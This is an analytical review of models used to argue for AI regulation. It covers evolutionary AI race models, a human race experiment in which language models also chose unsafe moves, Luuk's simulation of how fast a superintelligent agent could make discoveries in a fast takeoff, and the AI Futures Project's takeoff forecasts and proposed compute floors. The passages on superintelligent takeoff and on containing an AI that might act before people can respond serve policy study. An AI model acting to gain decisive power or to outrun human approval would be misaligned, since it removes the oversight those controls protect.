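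The winner-takes-all prize has the opposite effect, making regulation look more necessary. If developers shared the prize in proportion to their speed, as they share the market income, the upper boundary would drop to the lower one and the middle zone would disappear. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that existing models largely assume a winner-takes-all contest, which real AI development need not be. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 role-playing games in which people acted as governments and AI companies, and teams often reached the most advanced AI at the same time. The games were not forecasts, but they show that a single winner is only one plausible outcome.

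### From abstract boundaries to a rule

The boundaries are probabilities of disaster, and the formulas don't include training compute. To derive a compute cap from the boundaries, a regulator would need to know how the chance of disaster rises with compute, which can't be determined from the model.

Even a simpler rule, such as compulsory safety testing, needs measurements that nobody has made. The speed advantage is probably the easiest to measure. Laboratories could record how long their safety work delays each model, though they would have to subtract any time it saves, for example by catching faults early. The size of the prize and the number of serious rivals are matters of judgement. The chance of disaster is the hardest to measure, because it applies to a developer that skips precautions all the way to a goal nobody has reached. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) acknowledge the difficulty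 in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*. They cite David Collingridge's argument that nobody can predict a technology's effects until it is in wide use, by which time it is hard to control.

Han's model assumes that developers imitate successful competitors. Real companies do this too, but the developers in the model learn from the results of many races. If the race to advanced AI happens only once, no laboratory can see how the winner fared and then adopt its safety policy. Laboratories can copy whoever leads in sales or funding, but that gives them no information about disasters that have yet to happen. They may also plan ahead, obey the law or act on their founders' convictions. A model without imitation could produce different boundaries from the same payoffs.

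Even so, the idea that regulation can do harm has reached a general audience through The Conversation's *AI developers often ignore safety in the pursuit of a breakthrough*, which suggests that reluctance to regulate AI may be justified. The model supports a weaker claim, that the case for regulation depends on the risk and on what developers gain by ignoring it. The model can't establish which zone any real race is in.

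### People playing the race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a version of the game online for money. Each participant ran a company competing with one other company. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more in that round. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2.

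The winner might then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a stated maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Losers kept their earnings from the rounds and faced no setback.

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people; 340 finished, and the main analysis covers 338. For comparison, *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) gives the evolutionary model's predictions at its main setting.

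| Maximum chance of a setback | Unsafe choices by participants | Unsafe choices predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 99.2% |
| 60% | 56% | 98.0% |
| 90% | 56% | 1.9% |

The model predicts that unsafe play collapses as the risk rises from 60 to 90 percent, but participants' behavior did not change. Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered this comparison, expecting more caution at the higher risk. Their other preregistered hypothesis, that people who accepted riskier gambles in a separate task would play Unsafe more often, also failed.

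Participants played Unsafe more at 10 percent, as the model predicts. But Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10 percent group later, after behaviour had departed from their original model, and 69 percent of its members were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent group. Adjusting for nationality and other traits makes the differences between the groups statistically insignificant.

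One reason for the failed prediction may be that, oddly, a player can score more in this game by losing. At a 90 percent maximum, the model's winning strategy is to start Safe and then copy the opponent. Against someone who always plays Unsafe, a player using this strategy deliberately stays half a step behind and loses, but earns 16.6 points in an average race, whereas two players who always choose Unsafe expect 6.8 each. Participants may not have noticed that losing was the safer choice. A real laboratory could hardly rely on that, because a serious AI accident might also harm those who came second.

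Fernández Domingos and Han then refitted the model with weak selection and frequent mutation, and it reproduced the general pattern. This is an easy case of calibration. If all four strategies were equally common, players would choose Unsafe half the time. The participants' rates were only 6 to 14 percentage points above that, so a model with enough randomness was bound to come close.

The better evidence concerns how participants reacted to each other. Among those who had just played Safe, the odds of playing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just played Unsafe, which fits the strategies that copy the opponent's last move. However, Fernández Domingos and Han found this pattern by exploring the data, and it weakens in the type of analysis they had preregistered. That analysis accounts for some pairs being more cautious than others throughout, and in it the odds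 are only 1.3 times as high, just short of statistical significance.

The effect in the paper's title is weaker still. Falling behind made Unsafe play more likely when both players had just played Safe, but this was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. When participants had just played Unsafe themselves, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction. Pham and colleagues calculate that winners played Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers, but we can't infer motives from this difference, because both players race for the same number of rounds and whoever plays Unsafe more often necessarily wins.

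The experiment therefore gives moderate support to one behavioural rule, that people answer unsafe play with unsafe play. It did not test imitation of successful strategies, because each participant played one race and saw only one opponent. It also could not test the payoffs or the chance of disaster, because Fernández Domingos and Han chose both and told the participants what they were. Executives deciding whether to delay a product are not told the chance of disaster, and they have more to lose than a bonus of a few pounds. Because each race had only two players, the prediction that more rivals make safety harder also remains untested on people.

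Pham and colleagues had language models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, compared with 56 percent for people. GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average at 54 percent, but unlike people, it did not react mainly to the opponent's last move. This suggests that a simulation can match average human behavior without reproducing how people make their choices. In a separate check, a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time. Replacing human players with language models would therefore not validate the race model.

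### Extensions that change the advice

The result already reverses in Han and colleagues' original paper if the prize is so distant that ordinary market income matters more. Speed then loses its importance, and cautious strategies do well. With the same income and safety cost as before and no inspections, the strategy that starts safe and then copies its rival spreads once the chance of disaster exceeds 25 percent. But developers would earn more if all were unsafe as long as that chance is below 50 percent. Han and colleagues conclude that policy should encourage risk-taking when the chance is between 25 and 50 percent.

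That advice depends on who bears the risk. In the equations, a developer that copies an unsafe rival develops unsafely in nearly every round without risking a disaster of its own. If the rival's disaster also wipes out the copier's earnings, the 25 percent rises to 50 percent and the argument for encouraging risk no longer holds. *To regulate or not* includes this variant in its supporting analysis.

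Other extensions concern the form of regulation. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) finds that punishing unsafe developers can slow them but can also suppress useful innovation. Rewarding safe developers can, in several scenarios, speed up development while keeping it safe.

In the 2021 paper on voluntary commitments, developers may promise before each race to be safe, and the promise binds only if both make it. Anyone who breaks it loses speed as a penalty, while those who never promised go unpunished. At low risk, openly unsafe developers prevail. At moderate risk, the developers who prevail make the promise, keep it and punish rivals who break theirs, but develop unsafely against rivals who refuse to promise. At high risk, most developers are safe without any promise. A regulator would get the outcome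 the model counts as best in each zone without having to measure the speed advantage or the chance of disaster to find out which zone a race is in.

This scheme improves on blanket sanctions, but it needs strong enforcement. The model assumes that cheats are always found out, and in the main example the penalty cuts their speed from 1.5 to 0.5, half that of a safe developer. If punishing others heavily burdens the punisher, some cheating persists. The scheme also keeps the original definition of a good outcome. Where unsafe development enriches the developers but endangers everyone else, the developers that a safety threshold is supposed to stop can avoid punishment by staying out of the agreement.

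## A simulated technology tree that limits the speed of discovery

In the race model, the modeller chooses how much faster unsafe development is. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) uses a simulation to examine how much greater intelligence could speed up discovery. Luuk, who works at Pfizer and the University of Tartu, wants to test the idea of a fast takeoff, in which a superintelligent AI gains decisive technological power within days or weeks. Such a system might choose its experiments very well, but it would still have to wait for the results. Luuk concludes that regulators should worry less about how intelligent AI systems are, which training-compute caps try to limit, and more about what those systems know and are allowed to do.

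### The landscape and the agent

The simulated world contains 100 real hypotheses, each represented by a switch. Every combination of switch positions has a fitness, a number that stands for capability. Luuk calculates it with the biologist Stuart Kauffman's NK model, where N is the number of switches and K is how many other switches affect each switch's contribution to fitness. The program looks up each contribution in a table of random numbers between 0 and 1, then averages all 100.

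If K were zero, the agent could judge each switch separately. Luuk sets K between 2 and 6, so a flip that helps with some settings of the other switches may do harm with others. Modellers picture fitness as height and call a landscape with high K rugged because it has many peaks. An agent that accepts only improvements can get stuck on a low peak.

For every real hypothesis, Luuk then adds up to nine "noise" hypotheses that never improve fitness. A technology tree, a randomly generated network of prerequisites, keeps some real hypotheses out of reach until the agent has confirmed others.

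At each step the agent picks one available hypothesis and tests it. If the flip raises fitness, the agent keeps it and may unlock further hypotheses; otherwise it discards the hypothesis for good. A test takes 1 unit of time in the digital scenarios and 100 in the physical ones, however intelligent the agent is.

In the model, an agent's intelligence is a single number, β, between 0 and 1. With probability β the agent picks the hypothesis with the largest gain, which the program reveals to it, and otherwise it picks at random. Luuk calls an agent with β = 0.1 "regular", one with 0.9 "superintelligent" and one with 1 an "oracle".

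### Deriving the limit

Let r be the share of available hypotheses that would raise fitness. The best pick always succeeds, provided that a productive hypothesis is available, and a random pick succeeds with probability r. The chance that a test succeeds is therefore

β + (1 − β)r

An agent with a 20 percent chance of success needs five tests per success on average. Since all tests take equally long, the speedup from greater intelligence is the ratio of the two agents' chances:

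speedup = (β₁ + (1 − β₁)r) / (β₂ + (1 − β₂)r)

For β of 0.9 against 0.1 and r of 0.1, this is 0.91 / 0.19, or about 4.8.

| Share of productive hypotheses (r) | Speedup, β of 0.9 against 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 |
| 0.1 | 4.8 |
| 0.01 | 8.3 |
| Near 0 | 9 |

As r falls to zero, random picks stop contributing and the speedup approaches β₁/β₂, which is 9 here. So the superintelligent agent can't be more than nine times as fast as the regular one, however hard the problem is.

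### Six scenarios

Luuk ran each of six scenarios 100 times at each intelligence level and recorded how long the agents took to make all the gains they could reach. In two scenarios, ten of the hypotheses that unlock the most others are gated to represent approvals and mandatory waiting periods. Testing a gated hypothesis takes 20 times as long as usual in the digital domain and 5 times as long in the physical one.

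| Scenario | Noise per real hypothesis | Known at start | Regular agent's time | Superintelligent agent's time | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connecting the dots | 0 | 70% | 22.0 | 12.2 | 1.8 |
| Disaster waiting to happen | 3 | 70% | 97.8 | 13.1 | 7.5 |
| Digital | 9 | 10% | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| Digital with gates | 9 | 10% | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 |
| Physical | 9 | 10% | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 |
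| Physical with gates | 9 | 10% | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 |

The first two scenarios differ only in noise. Adding noise raises the speedup from 1.8 to 7.5 because the regular agent wastes more tests, while the superintelligent agent's time barely changes. Luuk rightly points out that a large speedup doesn't necessarily mean rapid progress, since the slower agent may just be very slow.

The oracle needed 902 time units in the physical domain and 9.4 in the digital one, almost entirely because Luuk set a physical test to take 100 times as long as a digital one. The oracle made about nine successful tests in either domain. The other times are also easy to reproduce. With r near zero, a regular agent needs ten tests per success, so 9.4 successes should take it 94 units (the simulation gives 90.3), and a superintelligent agent should take 10.4 (the simulation gives 10.5).

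The model doesn't specify how long a unit of time is. The oracle finishes its physical research in 15 hours if a unit is a minute, but takes two and a half years if it is a day. Luuk counts anything up to a couple of weeks as fast, so whether the physical scenario shows slow progress depends on the choice of unit.

### A bound found and a bound imposed

A bound can emerge from a simulation without being written into its rules, in which case it should survive reasonable changes to those rules. A bound can also follow directly from a rule, and then running the program only confirms that the code implements the rule correctly. Luuk's ceiling is mostly the second kind, since Luuk derived it on paper. In the runs, however, the speedup stayed below the ceiling even as agents used up hypotheses and r changed, whereas the formula assumes that r is constant. Luuk also got similar results with other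 random seeds, but every repetition kept the same rules.

Two of those rules produce the ceiling. β cannot exceed 1, so even a perfect agent gets only one success per test, and every agent's tests take the same time. One agent can therefore be faster than another by at most a factor of one divided by the slower agent's success rate. Perfect choices would make a laboratory five times as fast if one in five of its experiments now succeeds, and a hundred times as fast if one in a hundred does.

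The ceiling therefore depends on the baseline agent's β, which nobody has measured for human scientists. When r is near zero, an oracle is at most 10 times as fast as an agent with a β of 0.1, and at most 100 times as fast as one with a β of 0.01. The nearest real measurement comes from *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a review of automated laboratories. It found that choosing experiments by algorithm reduced the number needed by a median factor of six, usually compared with random choice rather than a scientist's judgement.

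Luuk also tested much weaker baselines, including an agent with β of 0.0009. The superintelligent agent was 82 times as fast as this agent in the physical domain, far below the formula's ceiling of 1,000. But the pool held only 990 untested hypotheses, so even the worst possible agent would have finished within 990 tests, about 100 times as many as the superintelligent agent needed. Luuk argues that the results don't depend on the size of the problem because the formula doesn't include it. That is fair for the comparison with the regular agent, but a larger pool would have allowed a larger speedup over the weaker agent.

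In *Errors and Artefacts in Agent-Based Modelling* (2009), Galán, Izquierdo and colleagues distinguish a model's core assumptions from accessory ones, which modellers add just to make the program run. They call a result an artefact if an accessory assumption causes it and the modeller wrongly believes that assumption is harmless. The fixed test time doesn't fit that description, because Luuk openly calls it the model's "strongest structural commitment".

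The rule that one test settles one hypothesis fits better. Luuk acknowledges that real experiments can reveal more, but argues that this would change little because the oracle already needs close to the minimum number of tests. However, that minimum applies only to agents that test hypotheses one at a time.

### Changing how the agent tests

A few changes to the physical scenario show how much the results depend on these rules. In each case below, the regular agent is unchanged and still takes 8,753 units.

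| What the superintelligent agent does | Its time | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Tests one hypothesis at a time, as simulated | 979 | 8.9 |
| Replaces half its tests with quick calculations | 490 | 18 |
| Spends three extra tests developing a method ten times as fast | 398 | 22 |
| Runs three independent lines of tests at once | 326 | 27 |

All three changes break the ceiling of 9. The third row is also relevant to Luuk's reply that a new experimental method needs testing too. It does, but the agent tests the method only once and then saves time on every later test. Luuk concedes that better instruments could make later tests much faster and that the simulation leaves this out.

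The benefit of parallel testing depends on the shape of the technology tree. The oracle still needs nine rounds if each of its nine successes unlocks the next, but it could finish in one round, or 100 units instead of 902, if they are independent. Luuk replies that parallel tests get more work done but often cannot shorten a sequence of dependent steps, and that running many of them requires resources and permissions that regulators can restrict. Parallel testing can also substitute for intelligence. With r near zero, a regular agent that makes 22 independent picks per round has a 90 percent chance of at least one success, the same as a superintelligent agent that makes one pick.

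A real laboratory has worked this way. In OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), the model designed batches of experiments that robots at Ginkgo Bioworks carried out, with more than 36,000 reactions in six rounds. After three rounds, it had cut the cost of producing the only protein tested by 40 percent compared with the best earlier method. Testing 36,000 mixtures one after another, at one hour each, would take about four years. Even with batches, the first three rounds took two months, and people had to handle reagents and improve the protocols.

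Better-designed tests can save time even without better guesses. When one test can cover many items, finding k special items among n takes at least log₂ of the number of possible sets of k in yes-or-no tests, according to the survey *Group Testing* (2019). Finding 10 productive hypotheses among 990 would therefore take at least 78 tests, while Luuk's least intelligent agent took 814 in the digital scenario. This best case assumes that all ten are available from the start and that their effects don't cancel when combined, as they might on a rugged landscape. Redesigned experiments still bring large gains in practice. NC State's *Researchers Hit ‘Fast Forward’ on Materials Discovery with Self-Driving Labs* (2025) reports a technique that collects at least ten times as much data as earlier ones.

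People disagree most about how often reasoning can replace testing. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It, the online companion to a book about the dangers of superintelligence, argues that old observations often already contain the answer. For example, Einstein's general relativity explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit years before astronomers tested the theory during the 1919 eclipse. According to the page, waiting for results would still slow an AI down, but probably much less than it seems. Luuk offers the Higgs boson as a counterexample, since physicists predicted it in 1964 but didn't detect it until 2012.

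We can't tell from one example on each side how often either happens. Calculation probably works best where scientists already know the underlying laws. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) argues that simulating new physics generally takes longer than real time, because the computer has to work at a finer level of detail than the phenomenon. Some fields would then still need many slow experiments and others few, whereas Luuk's simulation gives every test in a domain the same base time.

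### From the search to a policy

Luuk says the simulation is meant to test qualitative predictions, "not to replicate real AI dynamics", and lists what it omits, including competition between developers, the reuse of earlier results and knowledge gained by reasoning alone. By Parker's standard of adequacy for purpose, the simulation is a reasonable way to show that slow tests can hold back even an agent that chooses perfectly. But the recommendation to prioritise control and knowledge over limiting intelligence requires some idea of how large the effects of each policy are.

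In the simulation itself, limiting intelligence slows discovery more than adding gates does. Reducing β from 0.9 to 0.1 slows physical research 8.9-fold, while adding gates slows the superintelligent agent 1.9-fold. In the digital domain, the slowdowns are 8.6-fold and 4.9-fold. These figures don't establish which policy is better, because Luuk chose the length of the delays. If a gate took about 40 times as long as an ordinary test, gates would have the larger effect in both domains.

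Luuk also reports that gates slow superintelligent agents disproportionately. In the digital domain, gates multiply the superintelligent agent's time by 4.9 and the regular agent's by 1.6, but they add less time to the superintelligent agent (41 units) than to the regular agent (56 units). The superintelligent agent's proportional slowdown is larger only because it needs so little time without gates, and it still finishes first with them.

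The evidence for restricting knowledge is weaker. Luuk says that agents who start with less knowledge take longer, but the superintelligent agent took 10.5 units in the digital scenario, where it started with 10 percent of the knowledge, and 13.1 in "Disaster waiting to happen", where it started with 70 percent. The physical scenarios take longer mainly because their tests take longer. A separate comparison that changed only the starting knowledge found that agents with less knowledge took longer, but Luuk does not give the figures, and the agents ended at different levels of fitness. A regulator would want to know how long an agent takes to reach a dangerous capability, but the simulation does not define a dangerous level of fitness.

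Luuk concedes that lowering β delays progress in every scenario and defends the ranking with arguments from outside the simulation. One is that in a fast takeoff nobody could reduce a running system's intelligence quickly enough, so containment has to be in place beforehand. But a training cap is also in place beforehand, so this argument doesn't count against it. Luuk's other arguments are better: a limited system is less useful, someone else may build a stronger one, and even an unintelligent system can do great harm if people give it enough control. These are good reasons to require independent approval for critical actions, whatever the true speedup from intelligence is.

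Luuk makes an exception for purely digital work, where tests can be quick and an AI might act before anyone can respond. For these cases, Luuk proposes putting "physics in the loop" by requiring physical keys or several people's approval for important actions. That could slow an attack on a bank or a power grid, but it would do less to slow AI research, which consists largely of running code. AI research can still be slow because a large training run can take months, and models of AI-driven research progress are meant to estimate how much a shortage of compute would hold it back. Luuk's simulation has no variable for compute, so it cannot represent that bottleneck or show where a regulator should set a training cap.

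## The takeoff model behind proposed compute floors

Governments could also create a shortage of research compute on purpose. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting non-profit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, proposed that the US government do this with compute floors, which set the minimum share of a company's compute that must go to a given use. The proposal, *How to pace the US frontier*, would require a frontier company to use at least 70 percent of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research that it publishes. That leaves at most 5 percent for making its models more capable.

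Regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, so auditors would check that the company publishes its results. A company that used the compute reserved for published research to improve its own models would pay for that compute but share the benefit with its competitors. Companies also could not train on customer data or buy AI-generated data from others, since either would turn serving customers into research.

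As an alternative to the floors, the project suggests a lag, under which only models that finished training at least nine months earlier could help with AI research. It also describes a simple pause, in which all compute goes to customers, and a cap on each company's monthly risk.

The project offers 70 and 25 percent as examples and did not derive them from a simulation. It used its own simulation, the AI Futures Model, to estimate how much such floors would lengthen the takeoff. The takeoff is the period in which AI that automates its own research advances from automating coding to surpassing top human experts.

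### Three stages of automation

The model follows a leading AI company. It measures capability by effective compute E, which is training compute C multiplied by software efficiency S:

E = C × S

If training methods become ten times as efficient, a training run of the same size counts ten times as much. How fast S grows depends on research effort R and on how much harder progress gets as methods improve, which the exponent h describes:

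growth rate of S = R / S^h

If h is 0.5, for example, a company whose methods are already four times as efficient improves them at half the rate for the same effort. Research effort is the throughput of experiments, X, multiplied by "research taste", T, the modellers' term for skill in choosing experiments and learning from them.

The first stage, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), ends with the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff. The share of coding tasks that AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve as E grows. Faster coding speeds up research only so far, because the company still needs compute to run its experiments:

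X = (a × K^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

K is experiment compute and L is coding labour, both adjusted for diminishing returns, and a is the weight on compute. The modellers' central estimate of ρ is about −0.155. Because ρ is negative, no amount of one input can fully replace the other. If the two inputs have equal weight, 10,000 times as much coding labour makes experiments only about 6.7 times as fast, and unlimited coding labour makes them about 88 times as fast.

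The second stage ends when AI matches the best human researcher in judgement as well. In the December 2025 version, a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7 times the judgement of the median researcher, and AI judgement rises as a power of E. AI replaces the weakest researchers first, so the company's average judgement improves slowly at first and then faster.

In the third stage, AI does all the research, and better methods produce AI with better judgement, which then finds better methods. If judgement grows in proportion to E^m while compute and experiment throughput stay constant, the growth rate of S is proportional to S^m / S^h, or S^(m − h). Progress then speeds up from better judgement alone if m is larger than h, and slows down if m is smaller, unless the company gets more compute.

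The modellers express this as the time each doubling of research speed takes compared with the doubling before it. With the median settings of Eli Lifland, one of the modellers, each doubling takes 20 percent longer than the last, though doublings get shorter in 38 percent of the simulations. In the model that the project published in April 2025 with *AI 2027*, a scenario about the arrival of superintelligence, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the last. The difference is large over ten doublings:

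| Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings if the first takes three months |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 10 months |
| 1 | 2.5 years |
| 1.2 | 6.5 years |

Takeoffs are faster in the full model than in the last row because the company's compute keeps growing and better coding still helps a little.

### Which numbers rest on data

The December version has 33 parameters, by the count of the researcher Thomas Kwa in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). The AI Futures Project says that it grounds only some of them in data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. These are among the most influential:

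| Parameter | Mainly affects | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Current doubling time of METR's time horizon | Date of automated coding | Measurements |
| Whether later doublings get shorter | Date of automated coding | Mostly theory |
| Time horizon at which AI can replace all coders | Date of automated coding | Judgement |
| Research speed with unlimited coding labour | Length of takeoff | Judgement, with a 90 percent range from 2 to 201 times |
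| How fast AI's research judgement improves | Length of takeoff | How fast AI passed through the human range at other tasks |

Kwa found that changing the second parameter alone could move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The modellers think doublings should get shorter because AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of any length, which would make the time horizon infinite. If doublings stay the same length and Kokotajlo's other settings are kept, the forecast is 2034, five years later than his usual result. One reader of a critique by the blogger titotal tried the same change and got 2042.

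A further problem is that the model extends the judgement parameter far beyond human experience. At the December settings, an AI nine standard deviations above the median researcher would have about 45 times that researcher's judgement. The modellers' evidence for the shape of this relationship is a survey with 12 responses that covers only the human range.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project reduced its reliance on time horizons by adding two other ways to forecast when the Automated Coder will arrive. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue. The other, which it prefers, extrapolates coding uplift, meaning how many times as fast engineers work with AI as without it. In a simplified version, uplift minus one has a constant doubling time. Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is now 2, that the doubling time is five months and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. On those estimates,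 uplift minus one has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives an arrival date of spring 2028.

This removes the argument over infinite horizons but depends heavily on today's uplift. Kokotajlo's lower bound for uplift is 1.04, from a METR study whose estimate METR thinks is too low, while Anthropic's staff put uplift at 4 in a survey. With his other two numbers unchanged, an uplift of 1.04 gives spring 2030 and an uplift of 4 gives autumn 2027.

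All three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. But the three results are not independent, because he chose the parameters for each method and the methods share the rest of the model. The project also acknowledges that its forecasters may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views.

Kwa's own model is a better test of how much the structure matters. It has eight parameters and leaves out research judgement, complete automation of research and accelerating time horizons. Its median date for 99 percent automation of AI research is still mid-2032, so the general prediction of a large speedup within about a decade holds without the most disputed parts of the AI Futures Model. But Kwa took his parameter ranges largely from other such models and from asking colleagues, so the two models could share the same mistakes. He also thinks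 it isn't feasible to test his model on data from before 2026, because AI automated so little research before 2025. The same is true of the takeoff stages in the AI Futures Model.

### What the floors and the lag would do

To estimate the effect of the floors, the project assumes that the government imposes them once companies reach the Automated Coder. It counts 10 percent of compute as advancing capabilities, with 5 percent left free by the floors and 5 percent spent on safety research that happens to make models more capable. The August version of the model simulates the leading AI's training run, so the modellers can represent policies that take compute away from it.

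The project published the projections as charts and described only their general shape in words. The floors give society much more time during the takeoff, but most of that time comes at relatively low levels of capability. The project considers this a serious drawback because it would rather slow down late in the takeoff, when the risk is higher and AI can help more with safety research.

Kwa's simpler equations give a rough idea of the size of the effect. In his model, research output is proportional to compute raised to a power between 0.52 and 0.88. Suppose that a company would otherwise spend half its compute on capabilities, which is an invented figure:

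| Compute that advances capabilities under the floors | Reduction in that compute | Research is slower by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (safety research adds nothing) | 10-fold | 3.3 to 7.6 |
| 10% (the project's assumption) | 5-fold | 2.3 to 4.1 |
| 30% (all safety research adds to capabilities) | 1.7-fold | 1.3 to 1.6 |

The spillover from safety research into capabilities matters at least as much as the exponent, and the project had to assume a value for it. The table leaves out the effect of smaller training runs. It also leaves out the compute needed to run AI coders and researchers, so the slowdown after automation could be larger.

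The slowdown also fades because a company's total compute keeps growing. Kwa assumes that it grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029. At that rate, a company would recover from a fivefold cut in 1.7 years, so without feedback from AI research, a constant floor delays progress by at most about 1.7 years and does not permanently slow it. Slower growth in total compute has a more lasting effect. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of time horizons.

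In the project's simulation, progress under the nine-month lag is faster than under the floors at low capability and slower at high capability. When AI improves slowly, a nine-month-old model is nearly as good as a new one, so researchers lose little by using it, but they lose a lot when AI improves quickly.

If research speed depends entirely on AI and a new model's contribution doubles every 12 months, research with a nine-month-old model would be 1.7 times slower than with the newest one. If the contribution doubles every three months, it would be eight times slower. On these figures, the lag initially slows research more than the floors do only if the doubling time is below about 4.4 to 7.5 months. The lag would also slow AI progress, so the gap between old and new models would then shrink.

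The project considers it an advantage that the lag matters most in the fastest and most dangerous takeoffs. People who doubt that takeoff will be fast should also mind the lag less, since they expect it to change little. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog objected that capabilities would build up without real-world feedback on whether the models are aligned, and that it is hard to say when training ends. The second problem is serious for a rule that counts months from the end of training, because companies often continue to train a model after releasing it.

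### Earlier models

The AI Futures Model builds on Davidson's 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Davidson extended Cotra's framework by adding the effect of AI on research. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets out the three main equations of Davidson's model, which cover the production of goods and services, hardware research and software research. As AI takes over tasks, output rises in all three areas, which speeds up the growth of effective compute.

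With Davidson's original settings, the model projected AGI in about 2040. The AI Futures Project reports that compute and algorithms have since improved faster than he expected, and that the updated model projects it for the late 2020s or early 2030s. New inputs alone therefore moved the projected date by about a decade.

Epoch AI's GATE model, published in 2025, adds an economy in which investors decide how much to spend on AI. Its median settings give AGI in 2034, but its developers warn against relying on its quantitative predictions. The AI Futures Model leaves out the wider economy and takes the growth of compute as given. Under a compute floor, a company that has to sell 70 percent of its compute to customers might earn more and buy more chips, an effect the AI Futures Model would not capture.

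The direct predecessor is the timeline model that accompanied *AI 2027*. It used two methods to forecast when a superhuman coder, a slightly more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder, would arrive. One extrapolated the trend in METR's time horizons. The other estimated when AI would master a set of research engineering tasks and how long it would take to close the remaining gaps.

### titotal's critique

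In June 2025 the pseudonymous writer titotal published a long critique of that timeline model. One structural objection was to the accelerating version of the time horizon method, in which each doubling took 10 percent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes five months, the second takes 4.5 and the third about 4, and infinitely many doublings take only 50 months in total. The time horizon therefore becomes infinite in just over four years, whether it starts at a second or a day. titotal saw little justification for building such a curve into a forecast.

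titotal also found that the forecasters had done little to check their curves against past data, and showed that very different curves fit the few available points. In places, the code did something other than what the written description said. The mismatch in the code is a failure of verification, which more care could have prevented, while the lack of data limits validation however careful the modeller is.

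Lifland accepted some of the criticisms and agreed to change the model. The December 2025 version confirmed errors in the earlier one. The old code had a bug in how it calculated the speedup from partly automated research. The old model also unintentionally assumed that software research does not get harder as methods improve, which amounts to setting h to zero in the equation above.

They still defended the use of such models, partly because they believe that extrapolating trends has a better record than intuition alone. People have to make decisions that depend on when powerful AI will arrive, and those who reject an explicit model usually fall back on intuition, which is harder to examine. In the December post, Kokotajlo wrote that he did not trust the new model much even for timelines, but trusted no other single method more.

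That argument is good for someone who must guess a date to plan a career or a research programme. It is weaker for a regulator, who can often write a rule that needs no date, such as one that takes effect when auditors measure a certain capability. The best available model may still be inadequate for setting a legal limit. In the discussion of titotal's critique, a later comment asked for the December model to be validated against data too, but this has so far been possible only for the period before takeoff.

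### How the forecasts moved

With Lifland's median settings, the old time horizon method gave a superhuman coder in January 2027 if doublings got shorter and in September 2028 if they did not. The December 2025 model gave December 2031, between three and five years later. The AI Futures Project breaks down the five-year difference as follows:

| Change to the model | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
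| Smaller speedup from partly automated research | 2 years |
| New parameter estimates, mostly for time horizons | 1 year |
| Slower growth of compute and staff | 1 year |
| Experiments need compute as well as labour | 1 year |

About three of the five years come from corrections to the equations and code, and the modelers say these corrections changed their views more than new evidence did. The new model gave only a 9 percent chance that a superhuman coder would arrive before the old method's median date. Running the old model more times could not have revealed these structural mistakes.

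The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published about three months later, instead moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. New models had continued the fast trend in time horizons, and Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. If ten doublings remained, that would bring the date forward by 15 months. Because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, he also lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. This personal judgement removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months.

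Forecasters should revise their forecasts when they get new evidence, and these revisions were small compared with their stated uncertainty. In December, Lifland gave a 10 percent chance of a date before mid-2027 and a 10 percent chance of one after 2085. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) describe their shifts as gradual and complain that news reports misunderstood them. To reduce the confusion, they changed the default settings on the model's website from Lifland's to Kokotajlo's. This changed the default date on the website, although the model's equations stayed the same.

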